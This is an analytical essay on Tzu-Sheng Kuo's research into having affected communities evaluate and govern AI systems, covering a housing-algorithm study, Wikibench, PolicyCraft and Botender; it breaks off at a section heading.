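# Tzu-Sheng Kuo's case for letting affected communities set the standards for AI

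## The argument, and the housing study it started from

Tzu-Sheng Kuo is a researcher in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computer systems and how to design them well. Kuo argues that the people an AI system affects should help decide how to judge it and how it may behave, rather than leaving those questions to its developers alone. Kuo took degrees in electrical engineering at National Taiwan University and Stanford, according to Kuo's *Curriculum Vitae*, and began a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh in 2021. At the end of 2025 Kuo was still working on it, with Kenneth Holstein and Haiyi Zhu as advisers. Both advisers co-authored the three main papers that Kuo led, so the findings are a team's work.

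Kuo says on a personal page that the research aims at "transforming the current top-down and centralized approach to AI development" and moving it towards "community-driven, deliberative, and democratic processes". Community-driven AI here means processes in which an affected community shapes the design, evaluation and governance of an AI system. The affected community is everyone who uses the system or lives with its decisions, as distinct from those who build or buy it. An older biography by Kuo describes research into how communities can steer AI "toward their goals and values" and judge whether a system suits their setting.

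Kuo's papers make the case piece by piece. Reconstructed from them, the argument has four premises and a conclusion (the numbering is not Kuo's):

1. What counts as good behaviour for an AI system depends on the norms of the community it works in.
2. Developers, and the outside annotators who label data for them, often miss those norms.
3. Affected people with no technical training can judge a system in enough detail to be useful.
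4. Rules made together with affected people fit their circumstances better, and those people are readier to accept the rules as legitimate.

Affected communities should therefore help set the criteria for judging AI systems and the policies that govern them.

Community norms matter more for some systems than for others. They affect whether a moderation tool should remove a sarcastic comment, but not whether a program crashes. *Wikibench* (Kuo, Halfaker and colleagues, 2024) warns that test data from outside a community "can yield misleading conclusions about AI performance". Two later systems for writing rules, PolicyCraft and Botender, are relevant to fit and legitimacy. But a government agency could accept that its developers misread local norms and respond by hiring better researchers. That response looks much less adequate if people without technical training can examine a system themselves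 and find what the experts overlooked, so much of the argument depends on the claim that they can.

The conclusion is also weak in its use of the word "help", which could mean consultation, where people are asked for their opinion, or control, where they have the power to decide. The usual measure of the difference is the ladder of citizen participation, which the American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein published in 1969 in an essay on city planning. The bottom two of its eight rungs, manipulation and therapy, are not participation at all, since officials use them to educate or pacify the public. Arnstein classed the next three, informing, consultation and placation, as tokenism, because citizens may hear and speak, and a few may even get a seat on a committee, but officials remain free to ignore them. Citizens can bargain with officials or outvote them only on the top three rungs, which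 are partnership, delegated power and citizen control. People can therefore give detailed and intelligent criticism of an AI system without gaining any power over decisions about it.

### How the county scored need

The housing study was Kuo's first large test of what untrained people can contribute. In *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*, Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023) asked people about an algorithm that ranks applicants for long-term housing in one US county. The paper uses a pseudonym for the algorithm, but the county documents it cites describe the Allegheny Housing Assessment. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, launched it in August 2020.

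In 2019, about 800 housing units became available, while more than 2,000 eligible households went through an assessment, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026). At the time, staff ranked people with a questionnaire that asked about self-harm, drug use and risky sex. The county worried that applicants would hide the truth or relive bad experiences by telling it, and wanted a tool that could use records it already held.

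The procedure is short for the applicant. A worker checks eligibility and presses a button, and the software pulls the person's records from a county data warehouse covering jail, health care, child welfare, shelters and other services. In the version that Kuo and colleagues studied, the software then estimated how likely three events were over the next twelve months if the person stayed unhoused: four or more emergency room visits, a mental health inpatient stay under Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes), and a booking into the county jail. It combined the estimates into a score from 1 to 10. A higher score meant a higher predicted risk of harm and a better chance of housing. If the warehouse holds less than 90 days of history on someone, which the county expects in about 5 percent of cases, staff use a questionnaire that also gives a score from 1 to 10. A county coordinator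 makes the final referral.

### Eight comic strips and a blank panel

The county had published its design choices in long technical reports that few applicants would read. Kuo and colleagues turned those reports into comic strips, one for each of eight stages in the life of an AI system: problem formulation, task definition, data curation, model definition, training, testing, deployment and feedback. They adapted the technique from earlier design research with children, partly because low literacy keeps many unhoused people out of this kind of research.

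Each strip opened with a few panels in which a gender-neutral character faced a design decision. An empty panel and an open question followed, and participants gave their own answers before seeing anyone else's. The researcher then shared a few anonymous answers from earlier sessions, including some from other groups, and finally uncovered a panel showing what the county had done. The strip on problem formulation came at the end of the session, and its last panel stayed open to invite other ways of framing the problem. County staff had confirmed that the strips were accurate.

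This sequence has a clear advantage over an ordinary interview, because people had to think about a choice before they learned how the county had made it. Sharing answers let unhoused people argue with county workers without being in the same room. It also meant that participants who agreed had not always reached their view independently.

The team recruited 21 people: 4 county workers who ran the algorithm daily, 5 staff members at non-profit service providers, and 12 people with experience of homelessness, 5 of whom were unhoused at the time. Sessions were one-to-one and lasted 108 minutes on average. Each participant received $60. The researchers coded about 38 hours of recordings and grouped the codes into themes.

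### What people without technical training noticed

The most telling criticism concerned emergency room visits. A county worker asked the researchers to imagine someone who goes to the emergency room every week for two years, then stops because they have moved into a tent. The person's recorded hospital use would fall, but the worker thought their health would probably be worse. Other county workers expected that some people would go to the emergency room only to get out of the cold. The number of visits can therefore fall when need grows, or increase for reasons unrelated to illness, and predicting it more accurately would not fix either problem.

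Participants also explained why records can be incomplete. A formerly unhoused man had gone to hospital in pain and left after staff searched him three times, apparently for drugs. A woman said clinicians had assumed she was seeking free opioids and missed her cancer. Free clinics and street medical teams do not keep track of patients' records, and young adults or people new to homelessness may have no file at all. One county worker said, "the lack of engaging in a service is not a lack of need". The county's alternative questionnaire partly addresses this by covering people with too little history. But someone with ten years of records who has since given up on hospitals would still pass the 90-day check.

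Participants also questioned the choice of what to predict. One formerly unhoused participant thought the county favoured people who cause problems for others over people who suffer quietly. A service provider pointed out that inpatient stays and the other predicted events are expensive, and thought the algorithm might be "measuring more financial cost to systems that have power" than harm to people. The county describes the same events as indicators of harm that it wants to prevent. A night in jail can be both harmful and expensive, so a model trained on these outcomes cannot distinguish people in danger from people who are expensive for public services. The criticism identifies a real ambiguity, though it does not prove that the county set out to save money. The service provider proposed judging the system by whether people kept stable housing and found satisfying work.

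A few comments described a problem that machine learning specialists call distribution shift. A county worker said outreach teams had begun to find people who would never have phoned for help, so past applicants were a poor guide to current ones. A participant who had experienced homelessness said living costs and incomes had changed since the county collected its data. Others rejected ranking altogether because they believed everyone has a right to housing.

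Workers also had complaints about daily use. One had fought to get services for a man with a schizophrenia diagnosis who had lived in abandoned houses for two years and scored a three. Staff could run the alternative questionnaire in such cases, but the worker said "we're really not supposed to do that". The county's published position is that staff will always have the option of discussing a case when the score seems wrong. This account from someone who used the tool every day showed that practice differed from the policy.

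Participants learned from the comics that the algorithm did not consider race, and they disagreed about whether it should. A service provider asked how anyone could call such a system equitable, given the discrimination that Black people face daily. Several unhoused participants wanted an assessment blind to demographics, including one who identified as African American and said that "everybody has their battles". The county's own documents from January 2026 are hard to reconcile on this point, since its FAQ states that the model does not use race but its technical report lists race among the candidate inputs. Affected people can thus give detailed judgements without agreeing, and the study had no procedure for settling their disagreement.

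Field workers told the researchers that many colleagues in the county did not believe laypeople could say anything useful about such a complex system. One of these workers, who also supplied the emergency room example, shared the doubt and expected people to comment on their experience of housing programmes rather than on the algorithm. The doubt is wrong in its strong form, because people without AI training made specific criticisms, several of them technically apt. Judging by the quotations that Kuo and colleagues print, however, county workers and service providers made most of the sharpest points about proxies and data. People with experience of homelessness contributed more on the aims of the system, stale records and the reasons for avoiding institutions. It is also still unclear whether the comments would improve the model, since nobody changed it in line with them and measured the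 result.

### The limits of being asked

The study reached unhoused people through county workers and service providers they already trusted. There were good ethical reasons for this, but it probably left out people who avoid services altogether, whose absence from the records was one of the main complaints. The sample was small, and the researchers did not count how many participants raised each criticism. They also did not compare the comics with a plain interview, so the results may be due to the comics or to nearly two hours of patient attention. Kuo and colleagues call for more controlled tests of the method.

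The study also came late, when the algorithm had already been running for over two years. The researchers acknowledge that developers who have invested heavily in a system tend to prefer small repairs to a change of purpose, so they recommend using the comics before anyone builds the system.

Above all, participants had no power to decide anything. The researchers worked independently of the county, which had no obligation to act on what they heard. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services had held its own five focus groups with clients before the launch, described in its *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Report on Client Focus Groups* (2020). According to the department, clients and other groups responded positively overall, though people were already worried about missing and inaccurate records. Workers and service providers told Kuo's team that they remembered these early sessions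 and had heard nothing since. They contrasted this with the old questionnaire, whose questions they had been able to discuss at least once a year. On Arnstein's ladder, the county's sessions and the academic study both count as consultation. County staff had somewhat more influence on one point, because the designers of the alternative questionnaire dropped 39 questions that staff did not want to ask.

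*AI Failure Cards* (Tang, Zhi and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up on the same algorithm by a team that included Kuo, looked at what people do when they cannot change a system. Two local service providers, who were also co-authors, collected 45 accounts of harm from their own contacts. The team sorted these into seven recurring failures, such as misleading proxies and the lack of any way to contest a score, and told each one as a short comic. The seven match a published list of flaws in predictive systems, but the match is weaker confirmation than it seems because the team had gathered such lists before it began sorting.

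The researchers took the cards to 22 people, half of them with experience of homelessness and the rest frontline workers, service providers and policy advocates. Participants said the cards helped them understand why the algorithm failed, and they described how people worked around it. Some brought doubtful scores to the county's regular case conferences. A small group of workers and providers had written their own assessment to identify vulnerable people who avoid emergency rooms. Hong Shen, who co-led the 2023 study, has since developed the cards into an open-access toolkit. *CommunityAI*, an article on that project from the Block Center for Technology and Society, also reports that Shen's team worked with a peer-run mental health organisation in New Jersey to design a chatbot for its staff. This collaboration comes closer to the early involvement the housing study recommended.

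### What the county changed

The county revised the algorithm in 2025, in a way that some participants might have welcomed. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026), the revised algorithm adds a fourth outcome, future homelessness, defined as any shelter stay or contact with street outreach in the following twelve months. Future homelessness makes up half of the score, and emergency room visits, inpatient stays and jail bookings make up a sixth each.

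Analysts often grade a ranking by its AUC, the probability that it places a random person who went on to have the outcome above a random person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. For future homelessness, the old score had an AUC of 0.54 and the new one has 0.68. The department concedes that the earlier version "was not effectively prioritizing people who were at highest risk of homelessness". For five years, then, a tool for allocating housing predicted who would remain without it only slightly better than chance. This supports the participants' general suspicion that the county was predicting the wrong things, although Kuo and colleagues quote no criticism in quite those terms.

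There is no sign that the interviews prompted the revision. The department attributes it to better model performance and to evidence that its housing programmes nearly eliminate the risk of future homelessness. The two reviewers it names are academics, one of whom led the original development. The new outcome also comes from administrative records, so a person who sleeps in a tent and avoids both shelters and outreach workers does not count as homeless. Among people with scores of 8 to 10, the share who died was nearly the same under the old version (4.5 percent) and the new one (4.4 percent).

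The revision also moves housing from women to men. Men are more likely to be homeless a year later (38 percent compared with 26), and the share of women among single applicants with the top score falls from 30 percent to 23. A service provider in Kuo's study had argued that a young woman newly alone on the street is in more danger than someone who has lived there for years, and that the algorithm would give her almost nothing. When the department chose the weights, it decided whether the danger she faces now should outweigh another person's higher chance of still being homeless next year, which is a question of values.

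## Who decides what counts as a correct answer: Wikibench

Developers make value judgements when they decide how to test a model, though these are less visible than the ones in the weights of a housing score. They usually test the model on an evaluation dataset, a set of examples with agreed correct answers, and it does well if its outputs match those answers. Somebody has to supply the answers, and whether a comment is toxic, for example, depends on who is speaking and what the people around them find acceptable.

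The Wikibench paper, by Kuo and colleagues, uses African American English as an example of the problem. Earlier research had found that crowdsourced datasets systematically label harmless phrases in this dialect as toxic. Suppose a forum whose members write in the dialect uses such a dataset to choose a moderation tool. When the tool flags a harmless phrase that the dataset also labels toxic, the test counts the mistake as correct. The test therefore understates the tool's false positive rate, the share of acceptable comments that it flags, and members find out when their comments start to disappear. Improving the tool's score would not help, because the score measures agreement with the wrong labels.

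As a remedy, Eun Seo Jo and Timnit Gebru had proposed in a 2020 position paper that AI developers learn from community archives, such as the Feminist Archive and the Working Class Movement Library, where the people whose history is recorded often contribute the material and decide what to keep. They contrasted this with a "laissez faire" approach, in which developers scrape whatever is on the web. Scraping mostly yields trace data, which are records of what people did in the past, such as which posts they voted down. Trace data are plentiful and cheap to collect, but they preserve old errors and prejudices along with considered decisions, and they don't record what anyone thinks should have happened.

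### Labelling edits on patrol

Wikipedia already had data of both kinds. Volunteers called patrollers check recent changes to articles and revert (undo) the bad ones, which leaves a huge record of reverts. An AI system called ORES helps them by estimating how likely each edit is to be damaging. Kuo and colleagues cite an estimate that reviewing the 290,000 edits made each day across all language editions would take 483 hours without ORES, and that ORES cuts this by 90 percent. Its developers trained it on explicit judgements, which Wikipedia editors supplied through a separate website called Wikilabels. Each edit there went to a single editor, who could not discuss it with anyone.

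Kuo's team first consulted eight Wikipedians who had used, built or audited such tools. They disliked leaving Wikipedia to repeat work they were already doing on it. One said that collecting judgements during ordinary patrols would be "like sticking a waterwheel in a river".

Wikibench puts a small form on the page where patrollers compare an article before and after an edit. The patroller marks the edit as damaging or not, and as made in good or bad faith. These are separate questions because a clumsy beginner can damage an article while trying to improve it, and Wikipedia does not class that as vandalism. The patroller can also say they have low confidence and add a note. Only the patroller can change this individual label.

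The first individual label also becomes the edit's primary label, meaning the judgement the group settles on. Anyone may then change the primary label, just as anyone may change an article. An editor whose own label conflicts with the primary label sees a message suggesting a discussion on the edit's talk page, and Wikibench notifies earlier labellers when somebody changes the primary label. The software never counts votes, in keeping with Wikipedia's principle that "polling is not a substitute for discussion". All individual labels stay visible, along with the labellers' names. One participant worried that this openness would lead less experienced editors to follow the "big guys".

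### Measuring disagreement

A public campaign page lists every edit in the dataset and can sort them by how much their labels conflict. Wikibench calculates this by coding "damaging" as +1 and "not damaging" as −1, halving the value of low-confidence labels, and taking the standard deviation, a measure of how far the values typically lie from their average.

Suppose two editors confidently call an edit damaging, a third confidently disagrees, and a fourth thinks it is probably fine. Their labels are +1, +1, −1 and −0.5, which have a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of about 0.89. (The sample standard deviation, which divides by three instead of four, would be 1.03.) A majority vote cannot settle the matter because the editors are split two against two.

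The same split would have scored 1, the maximum, if all four had been confident, and 0.5 if all four had been unsure. A three-to-one split among confident editors scores 0.87, so the page ranks it well above an even split among unsure ones. That is reasonable if the aim is to find disputes worth having, but the score also mixes doubt with disagreement. Two editors who both call an edit damaging score 0.25 if one of them is hesitant, even though they agree.

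In their own analysis, Kuo and colleagues separated disagreement from uncertainty. They coded every label as +1 or −1 regardless of confidence, and plotted the disagreement against the share of labels given with low confidence. If people disagree and many are unsure, the edit is probably ambiguous, and more information or a clearer definition might help. If they disagree but are confident, they more likely hold different views. One such edit had split a link in two. Some editors called it damaging because it broke a style guideline, while others replied that it read better and that the guideline was not mandatory.

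A single answer per example would erase this information, which matters for pluralistic alignment, the attempt to make AI systems serve people whose values differ. But the information is only as reliable as people's reports of their own confidence, and a bold editor and a cautious one may tick different boxes even when they have the same doubts. Participants also wanted a way to record that the group as a whole was unsure, which Wikibench did not offer.

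### Twelve editors and 757 edits

Twelve editors of English Wikipedia tried the system for a week. Kuo's team offered each of them $150 and asked them to submit at least ten labels and join three discussions a day on five days. Everyone exceeded the minimum of 50 labels, and half submitted more than three times that. Together they assembled 757 edits. By their primary labels, 61 percent of the edits were damaging and 48 percent were in bad faith.

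Discussion sometimes gave labellers information they would have lacked alone. One editor saw nothing wrong with a picture added to an article about a Southeast Asian coffee until a participant in Singapore pointed out that it showed a company logo and broke copyright. But two or more people labelled only 57 percent of the edits. For the rest, the supposed consensus was normally the first labeller's opinion, much as on Wikilabels. The share was higher, at 79 percent, for edits added while all twelve participants were still active.

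The participants also rewrote the definition of damage. Kuo's team had defined the damage label as showing whether an edit "causes damage to the article or not", which is circular. The problem became obvious when someone added more links to a passage already full of them. One participant thought this damaged legibility, and another thought it was excessive but did no real damage. The editors took the argument to the campaign's talk page and wrote a new definition. They would compare the article after the edit with the article before it, not with the best version anyone could imagine. An edit that made no difference would count as not damaging. False information would count as damaging even if it was perfectly formatted, and editors would presume good faith until they had a concrete reason not to.

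This is good evidence for the premise that correct behaviour depends on a community's norms, because a developer could not have determined from technical skill alone whether surplus links are damage. The change also leaves a small problem in the data, since anyone who labelled edits before it and did not revisit them applied a vaguer standard.

Midway through the week, participants noticed that administrators had since hidden some of the labelled edits from public view. They decided to exclude these so that the whole dataset would stay open to inspection. As a result, the test lacked some edits serious enough for an administrator to hide.

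Finally, the editors noticed how many bad edits they had collected and wrote a warning that the dataset is not a representative sample and may be unsuitable for many purposes. It also requires a strong consensus before any use on Wikipedia beyond the project. Kuo and colleagues reproduce the warning in the published dataset's description, alongside a CC0 licence, which gives up copyright and lets anyone use the files for any purpose, so the editors' restriction relies on goodwill. The editors decided the dataset's definitions, contents and answers, but had no say over which model Wikipedia would run.

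### Checking the labels

To test whether discussion had improved the labels, Kuo and colleagues had the twelve participants use Wikibench to label 90 edits that already had Wikilabels judgements, without telling them about the comparison. The two sets of labels differed on 33 edits, 27 on damage and 18 on intent, with some differing on both. Five other editors then judged those 33 on an ordinary Wikipedia page, discussing them as they would an article, without seeing the earlier labels. Their consensus tended to match the Wikibench labels.

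The figure of 33 in 90 is a poor guide to the error rate of Wikilabels in general, because the team had picked edits likely to cause argument. The original labeller had marked 30 of the 90 as uncertain. In another 30, the label contradicted what patrollers had done, as when an edit was labelled damaging but nobody had reverted it. These two kinds made up two thirds of the sample but only about a quarter of the Wikilabels pool. Nobody rechecked the 57 edits on which the two systems agreed, so an error they shared would have gone unnoticed. The five judges had also signed up for or shown interest in the field study, and they too reached their answers by discussion. The check supports only the claim that, on difficult edits, a second group of editors who discuss them will agree more often with a first group that did the same than with one person working alone.

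### Two tests with opposite winners

The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit behind Wikipedia, had meanwhile developed a replacement for ORES called Revert-Risk. It learns from trace data that shows which past edits other people reverted. Kuo's team ran both models on the Wikibench dataset and compared their AUCs, which here measure how reliably a model ranks damaging edits above the rest. ORES scored 0.84 and Revert-Risk 0.79.

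The developers had found the opposite. According to the documentation that Kuo and colleagues quote, Revert-Risk beat ORES "in almost all scenarios" as a predictor of reverts. The published figures are for a multilingual version of Revert-Risk, which is related to the model Kuo's team tested but not the same. In *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia*, Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues (2023) trained this version on six months of edits and tested it on edits from the following week. It had an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.84 for ORES.

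One edit in the Wikibench data shows how both results can be right. An editor had removed vandalism, and the vandal kept undoing the repair. Participants judged the repair not damaging, and ORES classified it the same way. Revert-Risk flagged it, and someone did revert it, so the prediction was correct but would have been useless to a patroller. Wikimedia's *Machine learning models/Proposed/Language-agnostic revert risk*, the draft documentation for the version that Kuo's team scored, says the model aims to find edits that might be reverted, whether or not people made them in good faith.

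The reversal is probably not due to chance. With 757 edits, the usual approximation gives each AUC a standard error of about 0.015, so a gap of 0.05 would be surprising if the models were equally good. But the two tests measured different things, and each model did better on the kind of target its developers had trained it to predict. ORES was trained on labels from editors who had answered the same two questions used in Wikibench. Its training data may even have included some of the test edits, since 90 of them (12 percent) came from Wikilabels. It would be fairer to train the same type of model once on reverts and once on editors' labels, and then compare the two.

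The study also doesn't directly test whether developers and outside annotators miss a community's norms, because it had no outside annotators. Wikipedia editors produced the ORES training labels, the Wikibench labels and most of the reverts. The study compares deliberate judgements with records of behaviour, and it usefully shows that a model can get better at predicting reverts without getting better at spotting damage. The evidence that outsiders miss a community's norms still comes from other research, such as the work on African American English.

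The mix of edits also limits the result. AUC always compares one damaging edit with one that is not, so it does not depend directly on the share of damaging edits. It does depend on which edits are in the sample, and patrollers tend to look at suspicious ones. The share strongly affects other measures. A model that caught 80 percent of damaging edits and wrongly flagged 20 percent of the rest would be correct in 86 percent of its flags if 61 percent of the sample were damaging. It would be correct in only 23 percent if 7 percent were damaging, the share of edits that people reverted in the test week used by Trokhymovych and colleagues.

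The dataset contains the judgements of experienced editors. Ten of the twelve participants patrolled daily, and all had made hundreds or thousands of edits. The affected community also includes newcomers and anonymous contributors whose work the models flag, but they had no part in the labelling, and their interests may conflict with those of the patrollers. In the developers' test, ORES flagged anonymous edits at 20 times the rate for registered users, although people reverted them at only about 8 times the rate. The multilingual model flagged them at 9.5 times the rate. The version that Kuo's team tested has no such clear advantage over ORES, and Wikimedia's documentation warns that it too may be biased against new and anonymous editors. Still, ORES could get a higher AUC on patrollers' labels without that score revealing any of these disparities.

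Wikimedia also had a practical reason to prefer trace data. ORES needed a separate model for each language and supported 28 languages, according to its developers' paper. The version of Revert-Risk that Kuo's team tested can run on any of the more than 250 Wikipedias, including those too small to organise a labelling campaign. A small community may have no model unless it uses one trained on reverts.

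### A quality scale for Dutch Wikipedia

Wikibench collects the community's answers before a model is tested, but a related project found that such answers may not exist until people have a model's output to dispute. *Collective Meaning Cascades but Strange Ducks Swim Upstream* (Halfaker, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) describes that project, in which Aaron Halfaker worked with Dutch Wikipedians on a model to grade article quality. Halfaker co-wrote the Wikibench paper and, before that, the main paper on ORES.

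The Dutch editors had names for the worst and best articles but had failed since 2004 to agree on grades in between. They did not want to adopt the English scale, so the developers built a deliberately crude five-level scale, in which the middle grade depended on an article's length, and posted predictions for 100 articles. Editors' complaints about those predictions led to a second scale. Editors then labelled another 100 articles, with three people labelling each, and disagreed on 56.

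Much of the trouble came from a rule that every article above the lowest grade needed at least one source. Some editors applied it strictly, which lowered the grades of apparently good articles with old-fashioned references. After discussion, the editors moved the requirement up a grade and loosened what counted as a source. Meanwhile, a Dutch administrator who co-wrote the paper ran a page for "strange ducks", predictions that struck someone as odd, and reviewed them with other editors every week. A strange duck could mean that the model was wrong, that the guideline was wrong, or that the editor had misunderstood the guideline.

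The case strengthens the argument that norms are local, since two Wikipedias wanted different standards for the same task. It also complicates the idea of a community test, because the final model agreed with the labels 80.8 percent of the time across the five grades, but editors had settled some of those labels, and the scale itself, while reacting to earlier models' output. Halfaker and colleagues accept this and argue that people should ask whether a model is useful rather than correct. That works for an optional gadget that shows quality grades, like the one the Dutch editors got. It would be riskier for a system like the housing algorithm, where a community that slowly adjusted its standards to the model could end up approving of its mistakes. The paper is a retrospective account by people who took part, with no comparison group, so it cannot show that the model broke the long deadlock.

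The Dutch project used Wikilabels, and most of its work preceded Wikibench. No published study appears to have used Wikibench or its 757 edits since the original paper, and the editors' warning discourages doing so. Wikimedia has kept working with reverts. *CRS*, on Wikimedia Phabricator, is a planning task for adding Revert-Risk filters to the page where patrollers look for new edits. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025) presents a vandalism detector for Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database, and a new dataset for predicting reverts there.

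Explicit judgements from editors have other uses. The Signpost (2026), the Wikipedia community's newspaper, published a research team's call for experienced editors to grade articles in detail, so that the team can measure how AI use affects quality. The team offered $21 for every five articles.

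## Who writes the rules: PolicyCraft and Botender

The Wikipedia editors who tried Wikibench wrote a definition of damage, but it applied only to their own dataset. Kuo's next two systems, PolicyCraft and Botender, let groups write rules that take effect. They are relevant to the fourth premise, about the fit and legitimacy of jointly made rules.

The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems for generations. In a 1990 book, she listed what the lasting ones had in common, including that most people affected by the rules could help change them. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2025) start from this principle in *PolicyCraft*. They favor it because affected people know the local circumstances and may accept the result of an open process even when they disagree with it. As a warning, they cite a strike by volunteer moderators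 at Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, after the company enforced a new policy on moderating AI-generated content without consulting them.

### Votes, labels and alerts

People can agree on the wording of a rule while imagining different situations. PolicyCraft, a web-based system for writing rules together, therefore attaches cases to each rule, which are concrete scenarios used to test or argue about it. In the main trial, one rule let students use AI to brainstorm ideas for a course project, provided the ideas ultimately came from the students. In one case under that rule, Emily's group had no good ideas, so she gave a chatbot the ones they had discarded. The group adopted the improved idea the chatbot returned.

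Members make two separate judgements about such a case. They vote on whether Emily's conduct should be allowed, regardless of the current rule, and see other people's votes only after casting their own. They also label the case as allowed, disallowed or ambiguous under the current rule. Anyone can change this shared label, as with the primary label in Wikibench. If most people vote to allow something that the rule forbids, or the reverse, a yellow alert suggests editing the rule. If most people have a clear view but the label is "ambiguous", the alert suggests clarifying the rule. No alert appears when most voters are unsure, because they need to discuss the case before anyone edits the rule.

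This helps a group tell a dispute over wording from a dispute over substance. If 18 of 20 students would allow what Emily did and the rule forbids it, they largely agree and the rule needs rewording. If ten would allow it and ten would forbid it, no wording can satisfy everyone, and they have to argue about brainstorming itself. The distinction is less reliable when the majority is narrow. The paper describes no threshold above a majority, so a vote of 11 to 9 would apparently produce the same advice as 20 to 0, and nine people's considered objection would look like a problem with the wording.

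The brainstorming rule changed in this way during the trial. A participant added a case that the rule would forbid but they thought should be allowed. Others voted the same way, the alert appeared, and someone revised the rule. The final version let students use AI-generated ideas if they improved them or researched them extensively. Kuo and colleagues credit the rule's first draft to a participant, but their appendix lists it among the instructors' starter rules. A second group in the same class had the same starter rule but no cases. That group kept the requirement that ideas come from students and added only that students must record or cite any AI ideas they used.

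In *Botender*, Kuo, Seering and colleagues (2026) link this use of cases to reflective equilibrium, a method proposed by the political philosopher John Rawls. A person compares general principles with judgements about particular cases, and revises either until they fit together. PolicyCraft's alerts support only half of this, since they suggest changing the rule but never reconsidering the case. Making one person's views consistent also doesn't produce agreement between people. Two students could each have a coherent position on AI-written code and still want opposite rules.

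### Two classes, four groups

The trial involved 68 students in two elective university classes, both taught by co-authors of the paper. The researchers randomly split each class into two groups. One group used the full version of PolicyCraft, and the other used a version that let students write, edit and discuss rules but had no tools for cases. Everyone started with the same three rules on AI use. After working on them over three days, students voted anonymously for or against each rule in their group's collection.

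| | Class 1, with cases | Class 1, without | Class 2, with cases | Class 2, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 20 | 22 | 12 | 14 |
| Rules | 19 | 31 | 11 | 19 |
| Rules with majority support | 14 (74%) | 7 (23%) | 8 (73%) | 7 (37%) |
| Mean vote entropy | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

"Majority support" was a demanding standard because upvotes minus downvotes had to exceed half the number of students in the group. If all 20 members of a group voted, 15 to 5 would fail and 16 to 4 would pass.

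The percentages exaggerate the difference between the two groups in the second class. The groups produced almost the same number of supported rules, 8 and 7, but the one without cases also wrote 12 that fell short, compared with 3. Sparing people failed drafts is useful, but only the first class showed a large difference in the number of supported rules.

The homework requirements may explain some of the failed drafts. Students earned a participation grade by completing at least seven actions in each of three periods. Only students with the full version could add cases or explain votes, both of which counted as actions. The others had to reach seven through rules and discussion alone, which gave them a reason to propose rules that few people wanted.

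Vote entropy measures how evenly a group splits. If p is the share of votes in favour of a rule and q the share against, the entropy is

H = −(p log₂ p + q log₂ q)

Entropy is 0 when everyone votes the same way and 1 when the votes divide equally. One group voted 18 to 1 for a rule that let students use AI to understand course material. Here p is 0.947 and q is 0.053, so the two terms are 0.074 and 0.224, and the entropy is about 0.30. The same group voted 4 to 13 on a rule requiring students to submit their chatbot logs. Here p is 0.235 and q is 0.765, so the terms are 0.491 and 0.296, and the entropy is about 0.79.

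Swapping p and q does not change the formula's result, so unanimous rejection also counts as perfect consensus. A group could therefore get a low average entropy by proposing rules that everyone rejected. The entropy figures alone could not rule this out, but the shares of supported rules show that it did not happen in the groups with cases.

Kuo and colleagues found that the difference in entropy was statistically significant (p = 0.02). But their analysis treats the 80 rules as separate observations, even though only four groups of students wrote and voted on them. One persuasive student could have influenced a dozen rules, so the comparison is closer to two groups against two than to 30 rules against 50.

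The effect has a plausible explanation. Students with case tools gave ratings about 0.9 points higher on a seven-point scale for how easily they could understand why people agreed or disagreed. Students based a similar share of their changes on specific cases in both versions (58 percent with case tools and 53 percent without), so people reason from examples even without the tools. But 32 percent of changes made with the tools responded to a case somebody else had shared, compared with 19 percent of those made without them.

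Students from outside the classes rated the quality of the supported rules without knowing how each group had produced them, and the ratings did not differ significantly. Some preferred the PolicyCraft rules because they gave clear answers about particular uses, while others found them too detailed to keep track of. One instructor thought the PolicyCraft set was much better. The other could not choose, because that set captured important nuances but was repetitive. The instructors then made the final decisions, merging the supported rules into official course policies themselves and asking students for comments.

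The study leaves most of the fourth premise untested. Students in every group wrote their own rules, so, as Kuo and colleagues point out, the satisfaction of being involved cannot fully explain the advantage of using cases. But the study cannot show that jointly written rules are better than an instructor's, because no group worked under rules that an instructor had written alone. The researchers also did not measure whether students later followed the rules or thought them fair.

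The rules also governed how people used AI, not how an AI system behaved. All but one applied to students, and the exception barred instructors from using AI for generic grading or feedback. Students who broke a rule might lose marks, but the chatbot would answer them as before.

### Instructions for a bot

In Botender, the text that a group writes does change how an AI system behaves. Botender is a bot for Discord, a chat platform where each community has its own space, called a server. Communities usually get their bots from outside developers or from the few members who can program. Botender lets members write behaviour policies, which are rules for what an AI system should or should not do, in plain English. Each task has a trigger, the situation in which the bot should respond, and an action, how it should respond. One group of friends told the bot to react to angry language like an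 old cowboy calming his horse.

Anyone with access can propose a task or edit somebody else's. Botender runs the draft on sample messages and shows the bot's replies, which members mark as good or bad. After each edit, it runs the saved samples again so members can see whether a fix has brought back an old fault. By default, a task can go live once it has three upvotes. Members can see how a language model applies what they wrote, whereas in PolicyCraft a person had to decide what a rule meant for a case.

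Botender generates most of the sample messages itself. Language models search the draft for vague phrases, wording that is too narrow, and possible side effects such as discouraging newcomers. For each problem, a model writes a message likely to expose it, the bot replies, and another model checks that the exchange shows the problem. A final model selects the five most provocative examples. If a task mentions "inappropriate language", for instance, the system might produce a joke that some members would find offensive and others harmless.

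The researchers first tested these scenarios online with 90 people with experience of online communities. Each person read one of nine bot instructions and compared five Botender scenarios with five ordinary test cases, also written by a language model, without knowing which were which. Most thought the Botender set revealed more ways to improve the instructions. Average ratings for individual cases differed less. Botender's cases scored 4.1 for revealing improvements and 3.9 for being likely to divide opinion, while the ordinary cases scored 3.5 and 3.2.

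The test favoured Botender in one respect, because the researchers had chosen three instructions to illustrate each of the three problems its algorithm looks for. Participants also judged bots they would never use, and they predicted disagreement among other people rather than resolving any. Nobody rewrote the instructions to see whether the scenarios led to a better bot.

### Five days on six servers

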